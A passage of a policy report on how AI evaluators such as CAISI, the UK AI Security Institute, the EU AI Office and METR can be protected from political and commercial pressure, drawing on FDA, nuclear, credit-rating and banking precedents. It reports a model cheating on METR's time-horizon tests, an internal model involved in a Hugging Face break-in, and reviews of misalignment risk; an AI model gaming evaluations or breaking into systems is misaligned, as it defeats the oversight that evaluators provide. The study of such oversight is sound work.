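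CAISI's tests seem to have made little difference to the decision. Transformer reported that CAISI had apparently tested the model a few days before it went offline and that Fall had been briefed on the model's abilities. But it described CAISI as "only peripherally involved". CAISI had a clearer role in the fix. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

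If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that their department had treated as a threat to national security. But this is Anthropic's description of the finding, and NIST's list contains no report of the test. It is also unclear whether the researchers had reached that view before 12 June, so outsiders can't tell whether Lutnick overrode a finding or acted without one. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that when Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he cited an evaluation by the export-control bureau, a different part of the department.

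Five Democratic senators complained in a US Senate letter (2026) that the government's process was "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", even if its security concerns were real. They asked which officials judge a model's risk, what part CAISI plays and how a company can contest a decision. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, also criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. A published finding from CAISI would have helped here, whether it justified the directive or undermined it.

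### How Britain and the European Union compare

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 without an act of Parliament, as part of what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers could reorganise or close it, much as Lutnick could with CAISI. It has no regulatory powers, but it has far more money and staff than CAISI. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, and ABC News at about eight times; the figures differ mainly because Transformer counts the loan. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their June models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

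The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal backing. The AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to supervise general-purpose models, and the Commission exercises it through the Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, order a model's withdrawal and fine its developer. But the Office is part of a Commission directorate, and its head answers to a commissioner. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which protects the Office from those governments but not from the commissioners' own politics. The Act also creates a panel of independent scientists that can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model on its own initiative, though the Commission decides whether to act on it.

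| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Unit of NIST, with no statute of its own | Unit of a government department, with no statute of its own | Unit of the European Commission, which has powers under the AI Act |
| Money | $10m a year plus a $10m loan over two years | Roughly $80–90m a year | Comes out of the Commission's budget |
| Powers | Tests by agreement | Tests by agreement | Can compel access, order withdrawal and impose fines |
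| Publication | Optional; Chinese models and guidance since June 2026 | Optional; research and some model tests | No general duty to publish evaluations |

Politicians can remove the director of any of the three, and none of the three has a duty to publish what it finds about a particular model. The British institute has had a better year than the other advisory body. Its success probably owes more to money and friendly ministers than to any legal protection, so a change of government could end it.

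### What each protection would block

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would write the American centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) gives the centre less protection from political influence than Transformer suggested when it argued that writing the centre into law would help insulate it.

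**A statute** stops a secretary from abolishing an evaluator or quietly changing its purpose. H.R. 9363 would do this for five years and then expire. It would not stop an administration from reducing the centre's capacity while leaving it in place. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has existed in law since 1983. The defence secretary still reorganised it, and Congress's audit office found that this reduced its capacity to oversee tests, according to another US Senate letter (2026).

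**A fixed term** makes a director's departure more noticeable and can extend an appointment past an election, but it doesn't by itself prevent a dismissal. The US commissioner of labour statistics has a four-year term, but Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, hours after her bureau published weak employment figures. H.R. 9363 sets no term, so a secretary could replace a director as easily as in April.

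**Removal only for cause** means that a president or minister must show misconduct or neglect before dismissing someone. It is meant to prevent the punishment McEntarfer suffered, but it doesn't protect the director's staff or budget. In the US, the courts may not enforce it, as the nuclear regulator's recent history suggests.

**Separate funding**, such as a levy on AI companies, prevents politicians from punishing a finding with a budget cut, but officials can still keep the money from reaching evaluators. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve rather than Congress's yearly spending bills, but in February 2025 its new acting director declined to request the next transfer. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment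 for $100 million, which he later withdrew.

**A duty to publish** addresses the interference that CAISI reportedly suffered in June. The duty needs a deadline, because otherwise an official can delay a report until nobody cares about it. It also needs an exception for details that would help an attacker. Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish an evaluation but doesn't have to. The bill also forbids the centre to disclose a company's information without that company's consent, so a lab could keep much of an unwelcome report private. Even a strict duty covers only the tests that evaluators run, and a government can assign sensitive tests to a classified programme like the NSA's. Later officials can also remove reports their predecessors published. In August 2026 the weapons-testing office took all its public reports off its website, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons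 testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

**Reports to the legislature** put findings before people the executive doesn't control, and committees can receive classified material. Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary, not the centre's director, would write the yearly report. It would cover budget, staffing and worrying new capabilities, but need not include individual evaluations. A better clause would have the director send each finding directly to both parties' senior committee members. Legislators may still ignore the findings, and they can apply pressure themselves, as the Lincoln Savings case showed.

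A duty to publish its findings and a right to report directly to the legislature would have helped CAISI most in 2026. Both protect a finding even when the person who signed it loses their job. A statute and separate funding would matter more if the government wanted to close the centre.

### Plan B, 2011–2013

Plan B One-Step is an emergency contraceptive, and in 2011 girls under 17 needed a prescription to buy it. Reviewers at the FDA concluded that girls of any age could use it safely and effectively without a prescription, and the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed. On 7 December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered Hamburg to keep the requirement. Sebelius argued that about a tenth of girls can conceive by the age of 11, and that the manufacturer had not shown that girls that young could understand the label and use the drug correctly. President Obama supported the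 decision. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on a drug approval before.

Sebelius had the legal power because the statute gives the decision to the secretary, who delegates it to the FDA. Hamburg could be dismissed at any time and had no way to resist the order. But she published a statement the same day saying she had reviewed the data and agreed with her scientists. The public and a court could therefore compare the finding with the override.

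In April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, ruled in *Tummino v. Hamburg* that Sebelius's action was "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". He observed that very few 11-year-olds would use the drug and that the FDA did not hold other non-prescription medicines to the same standard. The government dropped its appeal in June, and the FDA approved Plan B One-Step without an age limit.

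The evaluators won because the law requires agencies to give adequate reasons for decisions and because a written record existed. Winning still took eighteen months, in a lawsuit that campaigners had begun in 2005, whereas the controls on Fable lasted eighteen days. The legal route is also narrower for AI, because CAISSI only gives advice, which a court would rarely review, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the law that Korman applied. A company could still challenge such a decision on constitutional grounds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was "on very shaky legal ground", but the controls ended before any court could rule on the question.

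### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has most of the formal protections that CAISI lacks. Congress created it by statute in 1974. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the law allows a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Fees from nuclear companies cover most of its budget.

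On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term ran until 2029, in an email that gave no cause. Hanson said the dismissal broke the law. The White House answered that the president may remove people who exercise his executive authority, and did not connect the decision to any particular reactor or inspection.

Trump had already taken more control of the commission's work. An order in February 2025 required independent regulators to submit important new rules for White House review. Another in May required the commission to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months. Shorter deadlines may just make a slow agency faster, but they can also limit what reviewers have time to check. New rules can change what counts as a failing. A president can therefore influence findings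 without contradicting any inspector.

Hanson's protection depended on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court refused to extend that protection to an agency run by a single director with substantial executive power. In May 2025, the Court let Trump keep two dismissed members of federal employment boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, and in September it did the same with Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court heard Slaughter's case that December, including the question of whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Most of the justices seemed sympathetic to the president.

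Anyone drafting a law for CAISSI should therefore assume that a clause protecting its director from removal may fail in court. The clause might be more likely to survive if CAISSI only tests and reports, because *Seila Law* still allowed such protection for lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. On that reasoning, giving CAISSI the power to block releases would make its director easier to dismiss.

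### The case for political control

Tests can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but they cannot determine how much risk a country should accept in return for better medicine or stronger cyber defences. In a democracy that choice belongs to people whom voters can remove, which excludes a technical director with a protected term. Evaluators also have their own interests, since many come from the labs they test and may go back to them. A president in a dispute with Anthropic therefore had some reason to hesitate over a director who had recently worked there.

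Distance from power can also make an evaluator irrelevant. CAISI was several layers below the officials who decided what to do about Fable, and they seem to have made little use of its work. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in Transformer's assessment the institute has more influence across government than CAISI. Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to Trump could bring it prominence and perhaps money. Kratsios, one of the two officials it would report to, had told lawmakers in January that it would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

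So far, there is little American evidence that closeness to political leaders gives an evaluator influence. If The Information's dates are right, Kratsios and Cairncross had been invited by about April to help manage the centre. Yet in June the centre had little say over Fable and reportedly lost its freedom to publish. In November its yearly allocation was still $10 million. The British institute's influence may come as much from its larger budget and staff as from its access to the prime minister.

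The argument from accountability is stronger, but it justifies political control of the decision, not of the finding. When Sebelius refused the FDA's recommendation, Hamburg's view stayed public, so voters and a judge could assess the refusal against it. However, publication may lead officials who expect an embarrassing report to pressure the evaluators sooner, and some findings about weapons are too dangerous to release in full.

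H.R. 9363 guarantees the centre's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Congress could keep that access and also require the director to publish a summary of each finding by a fixed date and send the full version to the relevant committees, though a president could still overrule the centre immediately.

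## Choosing, paying and contracting outside evaluators

Outside evaluators answer to neither a lab's executives nor a minister, but they can't examine an unreleased model unless the lab gives them access. The access contract usually also sets what they may publish. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in embedded evaluators, and the companies and the evaluators published some of the terms.

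### Publishing with the lab's permission

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. It classed unreleased models, their outputs and whatever testers discovered by using them as confidential. Another made the terms of the agreement confidential too. Under such terms, a tester who found a dangerous ability before launch would need OpenAI's agreement to reveal the finding or the clause that kept it private. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy and never made payment depend on results.

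METR worked under a confidentiality agreement of this kind when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

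OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's write-up. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But it acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If the shared scores had indicated danger, OpenAI could probably have stopped METR from reporting it. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

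Anthropic had even broader rights over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three METR researchers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms, and Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. It did neither, although the researchers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR evidently had considerable independence in practice in both cases. But we can't tell from published reviews how often labs use a veto, because the public never sees the reviews they block.

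### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic described its new approach to outside evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff now work inside the company and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

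The labs chose all of these evaluators. Anthropic's stated criteria include expertise in testing frontier models and independence, meaning evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower publication rights than METR. Accenture may find the independence criterion harder to meet than METR. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that Anthropic partnered with the firm to create its evaluation practice.

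Unlike OpenAI's other three evaluators, Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as a fourth independent opinion.

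Some evaluators reduce the problem of payment by taking no fee from the labs they assess. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff accept payment for the work, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR took no fee from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. It can afford this because it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to METR. But an evaluator that declines a fee still needs the lab's permission to return the next year, and donors may not fund every evaluator a larger system would need.

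The two companies differ most on access. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable. It can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and some of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can ask OpenAI for more, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. METR has more freedom, since it sets its own priorities in searching for misbehaviour, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results).

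Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem allowed to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

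These limits matter because one OpenAI team knew about the models' message board before the Hugging Face break-in, but the leaders who needed to know did not. An evaluator who could read staff messages might have found that warning, while one limited to the documents and people OpenAI had approved probably would not have.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
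| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the lab may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
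| What the evaluator may disclose about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The biggest improvement on the older contracts is the evaluators' right to explain what is missing, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to attest. The attestation requirement protects OpenAI from having an employee's careless remark published as fact, but it gives the company a say over some of the most useful evidence.

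A more serious gap in Transluce's terms is that it could not publish its results on a model like the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. It will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee would therefore see the results on a dangerous internal model, but the public would depend on its part-time directors to act.

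OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. In September it asked for time to fix problems before evaluators published them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A short delay makes sense if attackers could use a report to get past a safeguard. Contracts should cap the delay, since otherwise a report may come out only after the model has been replaced.

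Evaluators have tried to standardise such terms themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard setting minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it works under. Readers can then compare contracts and see which labs offer worse terms. The Forum cannot make a lab accept the standard.

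### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tested Anthropic's promises on one of the company's most sensitive subjects, how much AI is speeding up AI development. If models greatly accelerate their own improvement, safety work and regulation may not keep pace. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the question. It interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

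METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

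Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The report disclosed this and included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. Readers can't check METR's judgment, although they know where METR relied on it.

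Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked the company to justify the redactions, its head for the UK and Ireland repeated that reason in a letter of 4 December (White, 2026). White called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and declined to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

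Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Publishing details of how a leading lab speeds up its research would help competitors and could accelerate the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic alone decided which details were too dangerous to publish. It could have shown the full report to someone with no stake in METR's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and sending the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's models and could have checked whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusion.

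Even with the redactions, METR showed the public a gap between two versions of Anthropic's risk report that an evaluator who saw only public documents could not have exposed. In the version published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The fuller version, which METR read in private, gave a central estimate only slightly under two and added that it was "plausible" the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed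 the company's own early warning threshold.

Before METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on evaluators' private judgment. A financial auditor checks accounts against detailed rules, so a reader knows roughly what a clean opinion means. AI has no settled method for measuring whether a model might escape human control, and labs do not make standard claims that an auditor could prove false. She concludes that the evidence needs to be public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. METR's assessment supports her argument, because a confidential audit is most useful where experts already agree on how to read the evidence, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to read it.

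### Access that the lab can withdraw

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Bank supervisors can demand records and close a bank, whereas METR can only complain if Anthropic dislikes its findings. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially.

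Gyges is right that Anthropic has the authority to drop METR. Both companies signed a White House accord that commits them to work with outside evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and does not oblige Anthropic to keep METR or any other particular critic. He goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement achieves nothing, because METR published an unwelcome finding within three weeks of the announcement. Anthropic invited METR in publicly, so throwing it out would attract attention. Letting an agreement lapse or offering narrower access next time would attract much less. Evaluators could make it harder to exclude them in these quieter ways by requiring a contract with a minimum term, a published reason for early termination and the right to finish and publish any work they have started.

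A lab can also keep an evaluating organisation but reject individual members of its staff. OpenAI's approval is required for each Transluce employee who works in OpenAI's offices, and the company can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but nuclear inspection shows how the power to reject individuals can damage oversight even when a treaty guarantees the inspections.

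The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it must propose each inspector to the country concerned. If the country refuses the inspector, or objects at any time after the appointment, the agency has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to its board of member states.

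In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who specialised in uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the decision as disproportionate but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. Inspections continued with other staff, so Iran could still say it was complying, even though the agency had lost some of the people best able to notice irregularities at an enrichment plant.

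AI evaluation is at least as vulnerable to this tactic, because few people have the necessary skills and a lab may know which of them found its last embarrassing flaw. The contract should therefore require the lab to give a written reason for each person it refuses, allow only security and conflicts of interest as reasons, and let the evaluator publish how many people the lab has refused. A neutral body could hear appeals in confidence, since a security objection may involve private information about the person.

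### Why issuer-paid credit ratings failed

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. American agencies sold their ratings to investors until about 1970, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines a period in the early 1970s when Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to about the level of Moody's.

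The arrangement did the most damage with mortgage-backed securities. A bank assembling one could show it to several agencies, find out roughly what rating each would give, and hire the most generous. A few banks brought most of the business, so an agency that upset one risked losing many future fees. Standards could slip without analysts taking bribes. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

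Payment wasn't the only cause. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. Ratings of ordinary company bonds, which issuers also paid for, held up much better. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds, so no single customer mattered much to an agency.

Frontier AI looks like the market for rating mortgage securities, because a handful of labs control the access evaluators want. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but access could influence it much as fees influenced the rating agencies. So far labs have only a modest incentive to seek lenient evaluators, since a favourable evaluation gains them only some credibility. Rating agencies became far more valuable to their customers once regulators wrote ratings into the rules on what banks and funds could hold. A law that requires labs to obtain an audit will likewise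 make a lenient auditor more valuable to them, so legislators need to settle who chooses and pays the auditor when they write the requirement.

### Three ways to loosen the tie

In the first approach, the company still chooses its auditor, but a separate body oversees the auditor. The US adopted this approach for financial audits after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Compulsory fees on listed companies provide most of the board's funding. These companies still pay their own auditors, but directors independent of management hire them.

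In 2023, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately pick riskier audits. This suggests that inspection is worthwhile but doesn't remove the underlying conflict of interest. The PCAOB's survival also depends on politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its duties to the securities regulator, and the plan failed only because it broke the Senate's budget rules.

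Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and standard contract terms so that labs cannot shop for a favourable auditor. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain business from an audit system but would also have to submit to inspection.

British financial regulators use a second approach. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can order a firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the review covers and either appoints the reviewer or approves the one the firm proposes. The firm pays in both cases. The reviewer reports to the regulator, so the firm can't hide a bad result by ending the contract.

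The public may still wait a long time to see the result. In September 2016, a skilled person finished a review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The regulator published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018. For AI, this approach also requires a regulator with legal power over the lab. The EU's AI Office has something close to that power, since it can have outside experts test a model, but CAISI and the British institute do not.

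Kalkar and colleagues propose a third approach, separating the payer from the evaluator. AI companies would pay into a common fund, just as drug companies already contribute to the cost of FDA reviews, and a body independent of the AI companies would select and pay a qualified evaluator. The evaluator would then not need to please the company to be hired again.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories then polluted less. The researchers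 introduced the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy. A second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two competent teams can reach different conclusions about a model's abilities, as METR's range of 11 to 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators, and labs will resist giving secrets to people they did not choose. In 2010 Congress told the securities regulator to study a similar reform for credit rating agencies, a board that would assign them to rate complex securities. The regulator published its study in 2012 but never created the board.

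For the next few years, the British approach seems the most practical of the three for frontier labs. A public body could pick from a short list of evaluators, set the questions and receive the full report, while the lab paid and kept the right to object on security grounds. A common fund would be better once there are enough evaluators to assign. A PCAOB-style inspector would be useful under either approach, because somebody has to check the quality of the evaluators' work.

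### What the new laws require

American states have begun to regulate outside evaluators, mostly as *independent verification organisations*. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the measures. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency give that designation to organisations that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Organisations will need the designation by 2028 to act as verifiers, but the law doesn't require developers to hire one. A companion measure, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

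From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit of catastrophic risks by qualified, independent third parties. It is the first of these laws to make outside scrutiny mandatory. A developer could no longer respond to a harsh audit by going without an auditor, but it could still look for a more lenient one the following year unless the state also controls the choice of auditor.

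Connecticut's HB 5222 goes furthest on selection, setting up a pilot in which the state chooses up to five expert-led organisations to assess AI systems against the state's own standards. Virginia has only asked a commission to study whether such organisations would be useful, and an Ohio bill would offer a voluntary licence to those that can show they are independent of the AI industry.

Two proposals are pending in Congress. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give most of the licensing to the department's testing centre, now called CAISSI. Either would reduce the labs' power over evaluators but increase the Commerce Department's. An administration that wanted to silence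 an evaluator could threaten to revoke its licence, so a licensing law should list the grounds for revocation and let evaluators appeal to a court.

Kalkar and colleagues worry that these measures concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday uses such as screening job applicants. They also see the embedded agreements as an early sign of capture, because people may come to see evaluation on a lab's own terms as normal. That danger is greatest before 2028, while labs still decide whether to admit any evaluators. Illinois could reduce it by having a state body assign each developer's auditor and by giving auditors the right to publish their conclusions. It could also require labs to justify redactions to an official who may read the removed text.

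## Fixing thresholds, consequences and testing time in advance

An evaluator with secure access and a right to publish can still be overridden if people wait for the results before deciding what they require, because everyone then knows which interpretation would allow the launch. If the lab has already published a rule for how it will respond, an executive who wants a different response must break or change that rule, and outsiders may notice.

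A commitment made in advance needs a threshold (the result that counts as dangerous), an action the lab must take when a model crosses it, a minimum testing period, and a default that applies if nobody decides. A lab that leaves any of these unspecified can get around the others. For example, a strict threshold achieves little if the lab can launch a model before anyone has time to test whether it crosses the threshold.

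### Prompt corrective action

Congress wrote a rule of this kind for banks after the savings and loan crisis. Thrift regulators in the 1980s had repeatedly let insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover. Lincoln was the costliest example. The owners of an insolvent thrift had nothing left to lose and could gamble with insured deposits. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 therefore introduced *prompt corrective action*, which requires regulators to impose harsher measures as a bank's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) falls through fixed levels.

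| Category | Capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Capital, % of all assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 5 or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8 | Under 4 | Must submit a plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth and dividends |
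| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6 | Under 3 | Regulator must also take a stronger step, such as forcing a share sale or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | Tangible equity of 2 or less | Regulator must take control within 90 days, or document why another course is better |

The table leaves out two further capital ratios, and a bank that misses any one of them drops a category. The bottom row matters most here because it reverses the default. In 1987 the Bank Board could keep Lincoln open by doing nothing. Under the 1991 law, a regulator who wants to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open needs the FDIC's agreement and must renew the decision every 90 days.

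The triggers have mostly worked too late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed them in 2011, after hundreds of banks had failed in the financial crisis. It found that the triggers had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action cost the fund about as much, relative to their assets, as failed banks that had not. Capital is a lagging measure, since a bank may report a loss long after the loan has gone bad. The GAO recommended adding triggers based on earlier signs of trouble.

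Examiners often had those earlier signs. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of US bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and finds that examiners' ratings strongly predicted which banks would fail within a year. More than 80% of failed banks had faced some public enforcement action before failing, but only about 25% had been under prompt corrective action.

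A fixed trigger also depends on whoever measures the number. Banks often revised their accounts just after an examination, and Correia and colleagues found that these revisions could explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years. Some banks alternate between federal examiners and state examiners, who tend to be more lenient. Banks that happened to draw the stricter examiners early in the 2008 crisis admitted more losses. Among banks that failed, those with the stricter examiners closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. The drawback was that banks under stricter examiners also lent less. The examiner's judgment still mattered a great deal, even though all these banks faced the same capital thresholds.

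### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until the week it failed. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let the bank leave most of those losses out of its capital. By the end of 2022 the omitted losses came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity.

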